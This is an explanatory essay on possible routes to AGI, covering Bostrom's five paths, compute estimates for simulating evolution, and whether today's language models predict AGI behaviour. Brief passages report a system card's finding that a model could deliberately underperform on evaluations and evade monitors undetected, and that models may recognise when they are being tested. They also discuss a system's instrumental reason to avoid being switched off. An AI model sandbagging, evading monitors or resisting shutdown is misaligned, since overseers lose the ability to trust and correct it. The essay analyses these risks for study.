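# Routes to artificial general intelligence and what today's machine learning can tell us about how it will behave

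## What is a route to AGI, and how are today's systems made?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to reach AGI by extending the methods behind today's chatbots and software agents. Researchers have also discussed other possible routes, such as new learning procedures, simulated evolution, software copies of human brains and large groups of cooperating systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a well-known list of these routes in 2014.

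The variety of possible routes matters for predicting what an AGI will be like. Much of the current evidence on how advanced AI behaves comes from large language models, and it may be of little use if AGI turns out to be a different kind of system. How serious this worry is depends on how much that system would differ from large language models, and in what respects.

Definitions of AGI vary in what they measure and how high they set the bar. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat AGI as a family of concepts. Some definitions require a system to do most economically valuable work, some require the mental range of a well-educated adult, and some require an upheaval in the economy. Definitions differ even within Google DeepMind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define AGI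 as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, while Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for one that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They limit the experts to 2010 technology so that the experts can't win by building a superintelligence first.

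Because the definitions differ, people can agree about what today's machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, and that by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Part of the difficulty is that generality and level of intelligence are separate scales, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be general but not very good.

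### Three questions that identify a route

A route to AGI is a way of producing it. Routes differ in where the design comes from (engineers, an automated search, or an existing brain), what the system learns from (human text, its own experience, or nothing), and what the training rewards.

| System | Source of the design | What it learns from | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model of 2026 | Engineers | Largely human text, then its own attempts at tasks | Predicting the next word, then good ratings and completed tasks |
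| Go program trained by self-play | Engineers | Its own games | Winning |
| Agent bred by simulated evolution | Automated search over many candidates | Experience in a simulated world | Survival, or a fitness score |
| Rule-based expert system | Engineers | Nothing: people write in the rules | Nothing |
| Whole brain emulation (software that reproduces a particular brain from a detailed scan) | A brain | Nothing new: the scan carries over what the person had learned | Nothing during construction |

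Routes can differ in one answer or in all three. In the Go programs that Shah and colleagues cite, only the second answer changed. DeepMind's first superhuman version, from 2016, learned from records of human games before it played against itself, while later versions reached superhuman play from self-play alone. Engineers still supplied the design, and the reward was still winning. A whole brain emulation, by contrast, shares none of its three answers with a language model. The claim that AGI might come by a different route covers both kinds of change, which probably have different consequences for what we can predict.

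The language model's row is also the untidiest, since its answers change partway through training.

### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design or a close relative, in which the network draws on information from other positions in a text as it processes each one. The leading companies publish little about how they make their models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) is an unusually open account from a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released its data, code and intermediate versions along with six finished models. The largest has about 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them on any one piece of text. The biggest models are much larger. Kimi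 K3, whose weights are also public, has 2.8 trillion, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

**Pretraining** comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. The developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For each prediction they compute an error:

error = −log p(actual next token | the tokens so far)

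Here p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. The K2 Team did this over 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages.

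Such a model now learns only partly from text that people wrote. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining material that the K2 Team assembled are synthetic data, which here means worked solutions, rewritten documents and dialogues generated by software. Anthropic also lists synthetic data among the training material for its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. Most of this material presumably derives from human writing in one or two steps.

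The K2 Team then trained the model with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, a stage developers call mid-training. During this stage, they increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000 and added records of software agents at work to the training data.

The next stage is **reinforcement learning**, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward. Its first widespread use on language models was OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which was trained to follow instructions using rewards based on human judgements of its answers. Developers now also use rewards that a program can compute. The K2 Team put its largest model into environments such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A program called a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful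 behaviour more likely. The team trained five specialist versions this way, for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their weights into one model. A last round of training on demonstrations filled the remaining gaps.

The balance between pretraining and the later stages of training is changing. Genewein and colleagues write that across the field, over the past year, the later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining as the most expensive part. Individual model families can still differ, and pretraining took most of the computation for *K2-Horizon*. This balance bears on the second and third questions in the table, because a model that owes most of its ability to rewarded trial and error has less in common with one that only imitates text, even if both are transformers and both are called language models.

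**Reasoning at the time of use** is a newer addition. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do better at mathematics and programming if it first produced a long stretch of intermediate working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this skill to reinforcement learning, through which the models learn to try different strategies and notice their own mistakes. Customers can choose how much reasoning the model does, and its technical documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five settings from "low" to "max". How capable a given set of weights is therefore depends on how much computation the user is willing to pay for.

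**Tools** extend the model further. The model writes a request, such as to run a program or open a web page, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back as more text. Repeating this loop produces an agent. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that, in its tests, the model of that name ran loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. So people already join many systems together using ordinary language models, although this can look like a separate route to AGI.

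The **weights stay frozen** during all of this use. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI gives April 30 as its knowledge date. Any later information has to reach the model through a tool or the text it is given, which can run to about a million tokens. The model can use what it reads there, sometimes very well, without its weights changing. A month in a new job changes a person, but the model starts its next task with the same weights, plus any notes the software has kept.

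### Two senses of "current paradigm"

People often ask whether AGI will come from "the current paradigm", and the phrase has two meanings that give different answers.

The narrow sense is the recipe just described, in which large transformers are pretrained on human data, tuned with feedback and reinforcement learning, and used with frozen weights. Genewein and colleagues define it roughly this way, and they include reasoning, retrieval and tools. They report a fairly broad consensus that the recipe in its current form is not enough for human-level AGI. They list what is missing, including learning that continues during use, near-unlimited context, and robust decision-making in interactive settings.

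They distinguish evolutions of the paradigm from paradigm shifts, so they do not conclude that something entirely new is needed. An evolution is an addition that a large research community is already working on with frontier-scale models. A shift is a more drastic replacement, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes what looks like a clear evolution. The model's developers replaced three out of every four of the transformer's standard attention layers with a more efficient kind, so that it could handle a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation. They then trained it in the usual stages. The architecture is partly new, but someone who understood the old model could still understand this one.

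Other cases, such as world models, are harder to place. These are internal models that a system uses to predict the consequences of possible actions. Genewein and colleagues list explicit representations of world models among possible shifts, and the integration of robust internal world models among the evolutions. These placements may both be reasonable, since a world model could be a module that engineers add to a language model or the core of a system that replaces it. Anyone who forecasts "a paradigm shift" therefore needs to state what would count as one.

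Shah and colleagues use "current paradigm" in the broad sense, to mean scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and improving algorithms to make that conversion more efficient. Their examples include both large language models and the Go programs, which don't involve language. Very little falls outside the paradigm, and the two exceptions they give are systems that make minimal use of learning, like the expert system in the table, and mind uploading, which is another name for whole brain emulation. The boundary matters to them because, they write, many of their safety plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm displaced this one.

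Dreamer, an agent published by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2020, shows how the two definitions differ. It learns to control simulated bodies from camera images. As it acts, it records the images, its actions and the rewards. A neural network learns from these records to compress each image into a state and to predict the next state and reward that follow from an action. A second network then learns which actions to choose by practising in sequences predicted by the first. Dreamer belongs to a different paradigm in the narrow sense, because it uses no human text, has no pretrained language model at its centre and isn't a large transformer. In the broad sense it clearly belongs to the current paradigm, since deep learning turns data and computation into skill from start to finish.

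If a much larger descendant of Dreamer became the first AGI, people who had predicted "a different paradigm" and people who had predicted "the same paradigm" could both claim to be right. It is more useful to ask which findings about language models depend on features that Dreamer lacks, and which depend only on features that it shares. If AGI won't be a language model, it will depart from today's systems in the narrow sense. To conclude that none of the findings carry over, one would also have to show either that AGI will depart in the broad sense or that the findings depend on the narrow recipe.

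### Capability and behaviour

The claim that today's systems are a poor guide to AGI is ambiguous in a second way, because it could be about capability or behaviour. Capability is what a system can do, given suitable tools and enough time, while behaviour is what it tends to do when it has several options. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, may be equally able to open locks but use that ability differently.

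Most definitions of AGI concern only capability. Sarma and colleagues, for example, base theirs on measurable task performance and leave out the autonomous pursuit of goals. A brain emulation and a descendant of GPT-6 Astra could both meet such a definition, but we couldn't infer from that whether either would deceive its users.

The two can also move in opposite directions within a single product line. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Yet in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second finding is less certain. OpenAI cautions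 that a model may recognise when it is being evaluated, and that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Measurements of capability also have this problem, because they assume that the system is trying. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A low score from such a system could mean either that it can't do the task or that it chose not to.

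## What paths did Bostrom describe, and what did he conclude from them?

Some people who doubt that we can learn much about AGI from today's systems cite Nick Bostrom's list of ways it might arrive. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, enhancement of the biological brain, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. The book is about superintelligence, so the list includes ways of making people or institutions cleverer as well as ways of building a machine. Bostrom also wrote it when there was little to extrapolate from, because essentially all the AI systems then in use were narrow, as he noted in the opening chapter.

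### Artificial intelligence

Bostrom expected the core abilities of a general system to include learning, handling uncertainty, and forming concepts that it could recombine in reasoning, though he offers no blueprint for building one this way. The rule-based programs of earlier decades mostly did none of this. He traces the idea of a machine reaching human level by learning to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Turing expected to need several tries, but he thought the experimenter could work faster than natural selection, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

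Turing's child machine has a more or less fixed design and accumulates knowledge. A **seed AI** would also improve its own design. Early on it might do so by trial and error or with its programmers' help, and later it would understand its own workings well enough to invent new algorithms. If each version could design a better one, the system might go from modest ability to superintelligence in a short time, which Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion. Researchers lacked some of the insights needed to build a seed AI, and nobody could say how many. Bostrom thought that efforts might fail almost completely until someone supplied the last component. He also thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon write one on an ordinary personal computer.

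Engineers could use the **brain** as a template. They could copy it closely, which leads to whole brain emulation, or borrow only some of its principles, which gives what Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI. By 2014, AI researchers had long borrowed in this way. Artificial neural networks were inspired by neuroscience, and reinforcement learning drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. Bostrom reasons that the brain has a limited number of basic mechanisms, so steady research should eventually find them all. That is good evidence that machine intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show when it will arrive, and a mixture of borrowed and invented methods might succeed first. He leaves open whether AI will turn out like flight, where the first working aeroplanes didn't flap their wings, or like fire, which people first mastered by copying natural fires.

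### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Natural selection has produced human-level intelligence at least once, so one could try to repeat the process inside a computer. Genetic algorithms do this on a small scale by generating many candidate programs, testing them, and building the next generation from variations on the best ones.

Bostrom estimated how much computation a full replay would need. He assumed that engineers could skip most of biology, such as the evolution of metabolism, and simulate only nervous systems. Testing the candidates is the expensive part, because a test of intelligence probably means simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks. He therefore counted neurons:

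10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons each = 10²⁴ neurons

10²⁴ neurons × 10, to allow for all other animals = 10²⁵ neurons

Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run 10²⁵ neurons at 10⁹ times their natural speed. A very simple model takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations to simulate one neuron for one second. An electrically realistic model takes about 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times as many. Models that treat groups of neurons as a unit could need 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simple one. Bostrom estimates that the computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a whole year.

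The top of this range follows from his figures, since 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴. The bottom should be about 10³⁴, because the least demanding models take about one operation per second. That is a thousand times the printed figure, and Bostrom's calculation doesn't explain the difference. Correcting it would mean that simulating evolution takes even more computing power, so his conclusion still holds. In 2013 the world's fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, performed 3.39 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers had been improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, and Bostrom judged that another century at that pace would not be enough.

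To compare the training runs of 2026, we can use a common rule of thumb that training a transformer takes six operations per token for each weight in use. By that rule, the K2 Team's largest model, with 23 billion weights in use and about 17 trillion training tokens, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning. The companies with the biggest models don't publish their totals, but we can suppose that one of them used a thousand times as much.

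| Computation | Total operations, roughly |
|---|---|
| One year on Tianhe-2 | 10²⁴ |
| K2 Team's largest model, before reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| A run a thousand times larger | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Evolution, Bostrom's low figure | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Evolution, Bostrom's high figure | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The hypothetical run is about 10¹¹ times smaller than the low figure and about 10²⁴ times smaller than the high figure. Even if the largest real run is a hundred times bigger than assumed here, a faithful replay is still far out of reach.

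But engineers would not replay evolution exactly. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always proved lethal, much of its selection acts on things like immune systems, and it isn't directed at intelligence. Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would save five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or ten, or twenty-five. That uncertainty outweighs everything else in the calculation. For the hypothetical run, saving five orders would leave even the low figure out of reach, saving ten would bring it close, and saving twenty-five would bring the high figure within reach too.

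A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of the chapter, argued that the savings could be very large. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, calculates how to adjust every weight at once, whereas evolution must try mutations and wait for the results. The commenter estimated that this difference could already save ten orders of magnitude, and that judging each candidate in a carefully designed one-hour test could save about five more. Another participant replied that computation was the easy part, because nobody knew how to design the necessary series of tests, in which general intelligence would have to beat specialised tricks.

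Language models don't settle this disagreement, because they didn't have to find intelligence from scratch. They learned from text written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved. So they don't clearly support the first commenter, even though they acquired broad abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation in Bostrom's estimate.

The computation needed could also be much greater than the estimate. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens, so our existence doesn't show that evolution had a good chance of producing it. Bostrom imagines that intelligent life needs so much luck that it appears on only one in 10³⁰ of the planets where simple life begins. Engineers might then have to run the simulation some 10³⁰ times. He concludes that, without further work, we can learn little from evolutionary arguments about how hard AI is or when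 it will come.

### Whole brain emulation

An emulation would begin with a preserved brain. Machines would cut it into thin slices and photograph them, perhaps with electron microscopes. Software would then trace the neurons through the stack of images, rebuild the network in three dimensions and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful enough computer would run the result. If everything worked, the emulation would keep the person's memory and personality. The builders would have to understand the brain's small components but would not need a theory of how people think.

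Emulation therefore needs less insight than AI but much more equipment. Bostrom uses the roundworm *C. elegans* to show how much was missing. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers had known all the connections between them since the mid-1980s, but they still could not emulate it because they didn't know how strong the connections were or which ones excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. Better theory can make up for some missing equipment, because understanding how the brain works lets researchers leave out more detail. Bostrom thought it plausible that an emulation could represent individual neurons, their connections and a few facts about each synapse. The physicist Richard Jones, mentioned in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to go down to the level of molecules.

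Bostrom was confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, but he thought there was a strong case that it would succeed eventually. He cited a technical roadmap that estimated the necessary technology would arrive around mid-century, with wide uncertainty. He expected the first emulations to be imperfect. One might do a person's intellectual work but have partly non-human dispositions, while another might resemble an infant, able to learn but without the original person's skills and memories. He thought researchers would quite possibly build neuromorphic AI before they achieved emulation, using what they learned while working toward it.

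Experts disagreed about whole brain emulation. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was among the choices of 46% of respondents at conferences on AGI, but of none of the respondents drawn from the hundred most cited AI researchers.

### Better brains, implants and institutions

The other three paths start with people. Bostrom thought the most promising way to improve **biological cognition** was genetic selection. Fertility clinics already screened embryos for some diseases, and with enough genetic data they could select for intelligence too. Choosing the best of two embryos would add at most about 4 IQ points, the best of ten about 12, and the best of a hundred about 19. Within one generation, each additional embryo adds less and less, but the gains diminish more slowly when selection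 is repeated over several generations. If technicians could turn embryonic stem cells into sperm and eggs, they could repeatedly select embryos and breed from them, completing ten generations in a few years.

Bostrom estimated that this path would take five to ten years of research, ten years for the practice to spread, and another twenty or more for the resulting children to start work. He concluded that society would see little effect before mid-century. He considered the path clearly feasible, but slow, and likely to end in fairly weak forms of superintelligence. Machines have much greater potential. Even the transistors of 2014 worked ten million times faster than neurons.

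Bostrom thought **brain–computer interfaces** were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, so healthy people would want a large benefit in return. That benefit is hard to identify, since the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. The bottleneck is how fast the brain can make sense of information, and a faster connection would not change that. Sending thoughts straight from one brain to another would also require real-time translation, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Bostrom suspected that anyone who could build such a translator could also build a human-level AI.

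Improved **networks and organisations** could make groups of people more intelligent without changing any individual. The limits are the members' abilities, the effort of communicating, and institutional failings such as status games and concealed information. Bostrom thought a weak collective superintelligence might emerge in the long run, but better institutions would more likely just speed up other work.

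This path concerns people linked to one another and to tools, not the teams of AI agents that companies now run. Bostrom came closer to describing such teams when he discussed the idea that the internet might "wake up". In the version he considered more plausible, engineers spend years improving search, data formats and software agents until the parts together form a unified intelligence. He treated that as a version of the AI path.

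### One destination or several

Bostrom's main conclusion from the variety of paths is that superintelligence will probably arrive somehow, because if one path turns out to be blocked, others remain. The reasoning is elementary probability. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that three paths have independent chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of ever succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

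1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 75%

Real paths aren't independent, since a collapse in chip manufacturing would stop several at once. Still, adding a path can never lower the total.

This calculation does not show where each path leads. Bostrom writes, "That there are multiple paths does not entail that there are multiple destinations." His reason is that progress on one path can bring about progress on another. Cleverer people and better institutions would speed up both whole brain emulation and AI. If emulation came first, AI would probably follow, because Bostrom considers mature AI the more powerful technology. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's argument, accordingly shows only AI and whole brain emulation leading to full superintelligence.

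Bostrom writes that even if the route makes little difference to the capabilities we end up with, it might well affect how those capabilities are used and how much control people have over them. In the terms of the previous section, he expects the route to matter more for behaviour than for capability.

In the chapter, Bostrom does not infer from the number of routes that existing AI is a poor guide to AGI, though other people have. Some passages in the book do suggest that it is a poor guide. If a seed AI might fail until its last component is in place, its immediate predecessors could look unimpressive and reveal little. Bostrom also expected most AIs to be "extremely alien", and remarked that AI researchers had a weak record of predicting the shape of advances in their field. But these claims are all about the AI path, and would be just as strong or weak if it were the only one.

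Bostrom considered some of the five paths more likely than others. He thought it fairly probable that AI would come first even if emulation progressed quickly, and Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, read him as defending AI as the most plausible route. At the time, mainly sceptics about the danger cited existing AI systems, arguing that their limitations were a reason not to worry. Brundage replied that this missed the point, because making highly intelligent systems safe could be hard enough to justify starting decades ahead.

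### How well the builders would understand the result

The AI path covers very different projects, and Bostrom thought some were safer than others. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he compared them by how much their builders would need to understand.

Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach built from first principles, with little or nothing taken from biology. He thought it was more likely to force programmers to understand deeply what they were making, and ideally they could prove theorems about how the system would behave as its intelligence grew. He considered neuromorphic AI less desirable because people can copy a mechanism without knowing why it works, as a student can pass an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He objected to brute force, such as the heavy use of genetic algorithms, for the same reason, because massive hardware can partly substitute for insight. He didn't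 rank neuromorphic AI and brute force against each other.

Understanding a system's design doesn't make it safe, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent if it had a physically impossible amount of computing power. Researchers know exactly how it is defined, yet Bostrom's best guess is that it would destroy the world. Understanding the design still helps, because researchers could discover the danger before switching the system on.

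In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that if we funded brain research because we thought emulations would be the safest kind of machine intelligence, we might get neuromorphic AI first. He expected neuromorphic AI to be less safe on average than AI built without copying the brain. It could combine an emulation's poorly understood machinery with motives that aren't human. Faster computers also worried him, partly because they make brute-force methods more attractive.

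Today's language models would probably come low in this ranking. Training sets their weights automatically, using an enormous amount of computation, and nobody can derive the resulting model's behaviour from first principles. OpenAI therefore needed simulated tasks to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves.

### Three ways of predicting a superintelligence

Two years before the book, Bostrom (2012) asked in *The Superintelligent Will* how we could predict the behaviour of a mind that didn't yet exist. This is difficult because, according to what he calls the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach, so knowing that a system is very intelligent doesn't tell us what its goals are. Bostrom still thought we could predict its behaviour in at least three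 ways.

**Design competence** means that the builders can give the system a stable goal of their choosing. If they can, knowing who will build it and what they will want may let us predict something about its behaviour before it exists. **Inheritance** means that a system made directly from a human template may keep that person's motives. Bostrom urges caution here, because copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. **Convergent instrumental reasons** are reasons to pursue things that help with almost any goal. For example, a system whose goal is to count sand has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't count once it is switched off. This prediction requires almost no knowledge of the final goal, though whether real systems will reason like this is disputed.

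Of these, Bostrom ties only inheritance to a particular route. His other remarks suggest where the rest would apply.

| Way of predicting | What we need to know | Where it works best | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design competence | What the builders want, and that they can instil it | AI built from first principles | Simulated evolution, and neuromorphic AI that its builders only partly understand |
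| Inheritance | The motives of the human template | Faithful brain emulation and, by extension, enhanced people | AI with no human template |
| Convergent instrumental reasons | That the system pursues some goal intelligently | Any route that ends in a capable agent with lasting goals | Systems without lasting goals |

Even an emulation might not reliably inherit the values of the person it copies. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a later chapter, says that copying someone's values might take a more exact emulation than copying their ability to work, so the first useful emulations might not be exact enough to be predictable. A perfect copy would also be risky, since people can be selfish and cruel, and nobody knows how a person would act with vastly greater intelligence and a chance to dominate the world.

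Bostrom's list does not include studying earlier, weaker systems and extrapolating from them, which is understandable because no general system existed to study in 2012. He wrote of "at least three directions", which leaves room for others, and his argument does not rule this one out.

### Today's models and the 2014 picture

Bostrom did not expect general AI to come especially soon. The combined expert surveys in his 2014 book gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and he thought they put too little weight on later dates. The book also doesn't cover the technology that came to dominate, the architecture behind ChatGPT, because the key paper came out only in 2017 (Quillette, 2024).

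His categories have held up better than that might suggest. A language model is much like Turing's child machine, since it has a fixed architecture and acquires nearly all its content through learning. It also combines methods inspired by the brain with purely artificial ones, as Bostrom thought the first successful system might. It looks much less like a seed AI written at home by one person with the right insight.

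Bostrom's 2014 account fits today's language models worst on motivation. He saw no reason to expect love, hate or pride in a typical AI, because engineers would have to make a deliberate, expensive effort to recreate them. Language models learn to express all three as a by-product of predicting human text. The models may have nothing resembling the underlying motives, but their developers did not have to build the expression in, and much of the later work has gone into shaping or suppressing it. So a language model may inherit something from people without being a copy of any person, a possibility that Bostrom's example of a scanned brain doesn't cover.

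## If there are many routes, does it follow that today's systems tell us little?

Bostrom used the variety of routes to argue that superintelligence will probably arrive somehow. The same variety can support a more sceptical argument about what we know:

1. AGI could come by several routes.
2. Some of these routes differ fundamentally from current machine learning.
3. An AGI's capabilities and behaviour depend on the route that produced it.
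4. So evidence from current systems tells us little about AGI.

The first three statements are plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. All three could be true even if there were a 95% chance that AGI will be a large language model with a few additions, in which case today's models would be a fairly good guide. The conclusion also requires that AGI will probably come by a different route, and that the difference affects whatever we are trying to predict. Most of the disagreement is about these two assumptions.

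### Who argues this

Few people have defended all four steps together. Among those who start from Bostrom's paths, Eth (2017) comes close in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, which compares AGI programmed from scratch, neuromorphic AGI and whole brain emulation. Eth complains that most research on giving AGI human values assumes the first kind, often as an extension of machine learning, even though "each avenue poses different challenges". This supports the claim that behaviour depends on the route. But Eth recommends studying the neglected routes as well, and doesn't conclude that research on machine learning is uninformative.

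The fullest case for the conclusion is Jon Gauthier's *Conceptual issues in AI safety* (2018), which argues from the history of transport rather than from Bostrom's list. In the 1890s New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses. Their manure turned to dust in dry weather and flooded the streets in wet weather, and the flies it attracted spread typhoid. A sensible city planner would have looked for better ways to remove manure. Then cars and electric trams replaced the horses, and cities had to deal with exhaust fumes and drunk drivers instead of manure.

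Gauthier thinks AI safety researchers could be in the planner's position. Some of the problems they study may vanish with the current technology. Others may remain but need different solutions, just as horses and cars both hit pedestrians but airbags don't help against a runaway horse. He lists features of machine learning that might not last, including the separation between training and use, reinforcement learning, gradient-based learning, and the idea that a system optimises a definite task. He expects most of these to be obsolete within decades, though he says this is only an intuition.

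Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make a milder version of the point in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020). They warn that researchers who misjudge future paradigms may spend their time "analysing scenarios that will not take place in the future". One of their examples is the large literature on adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image so that a neural network misreads it. Many of the proposed defences assume an attacker with unrealistic knowledge and opportunities. They also surveyed the research literature and found that safety work concentrated heavily on certain paradigms and did too little to anticipate new ones.

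Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects on engineering grounds in the Time interview *Yann LeCun*, where he compares AI with the turbojet. Anyone can imagine ways for a jet engine to explode, he argues, but making one reliable takes detailed engineering, and nobody can do that engineering for superintelligence because "we don't even have a good design" for it yet. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can finish the safety work now, but a weaker reason to ignore existing systems, since people learned a good deal about fuel, heat and metal fatigue before they built turbojets.

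### Possible routes and probable routes

We can't infer how likely each route is from the number of possible routes, which depends on how we count them. Three of Bostrom's five paths lead to cleverer people or institutions, which are not AGI, and today's machine learning falls inside his path for artificial intelligence. Someone else could divide machine learning into ten routes and put everything else into one, without changing what is likely to happen.

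Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that several paths should succeed eventually but "we don't know which of them will get there first". We can be uncertain about this and still think one path is much more likely than the others to be first.

Having many routes might even favour the current one. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* (2018) describes a conference session that Jan Leike, a safety researcher, ran with a colleague. One participant suggested that if there are many ways to build AGI, the approaches with the most money and effort behind them are more likely to succeed, provided they can work at all.

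A simple model shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any short period, and that this rate rises with the effort spent on the route and falls with its difficulty. If the routes are independent, then

chance that a route comes first = its rate ÷ the sum of all the rates

In an invented example, machine learning receives 90% of the effort and four other routes share the remaining 10%. If all five are equally difficult, machine learning has a 90% chance of coming first. If it is ten times as difficult as the others, its relative rate of success falls from 90 to 9 while the others still total 10, so its chance is 9/19, or about 47%. A sceptic therefore needs a reason to think that machine learning is much harder than it looks, or that it can't succeed, beyond the fact that other routes exist.

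Some researchers think so. According to Sarma and colleagues, one of the main disagreements among forecasts of AGI is whether scaled-up deep learning will be enough. In the most pessimistic view they describe, current architectures can't reach AGI and can't invent the architectures that would. Machine learning would then have a rate of zero in the model above, however much companies spend. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, think that even systems that fall short of AGI may speed up the search for whatever replaces them.

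That possibility weakens the sceptical argument. If language models do much of the work of designing their successor, their behaviour as researchers matters even if the successor works on entirely different principles. We would want to know whether they report their results honestly and test their designs properly. Eth uses similar reasoning about brain emulations, which he would like to come first partly because fast, careful emulated researchers might build the next kind of AGI more safely than we would.

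### Does a different mechanism mean different behaviour?

The route does matter for some behaviour. Eth follows Bostrom in ranking neuromorphic AI as the least safe kind, and he sketches expected safety against resemblance to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls as designs become messier, then rises steeply once the copy is close enough to bring human values with it. The curve comes from reasoning, not data, but both effects are real possibilities, and neither has much to do with intelligence itself.

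A change of mechanism doesn't always change behaviour. Mechanical and electronic calculators work differently, but both give 56 for seven times eight because there is only one right answer. In general, the more precisely a task defines success, the more alike two competent systems will behave on it. Their mechanisms have more influence on behaviour that the task leaves open, such as what they do when they fail, or which action they choose when several would achieve the goal equally well. Unfortunately, many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are ones that the task leaves open.

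Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish the technique behind a system from the kind of system it is, which they call the artefact. They list 14 families of technique, such as neural networks and planning, and ten kinds of artefact, such as agents, conversational systems and swarms. Some safety issues come from a particular combination of technique and artefact. For example, a program that sorts things into categories is much harder to interpret if it is a deep neural network than if it is a simple decision tree. Other issues come mainly from the artefact. A self-driving car raises broader safety concerns than a system that helps a human driver, whatever software it runs. Researchers can study a few issues, such as how to align a system's values with ours, without committing to either a technique or an artefact.

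A new route to AGI might therefore use a different technique to produce the same kind of system. If people want an agent that can run a company or a laboratory for a month, they will probably want one however it is built, and handing over that much control will still carry some of the same hazards.

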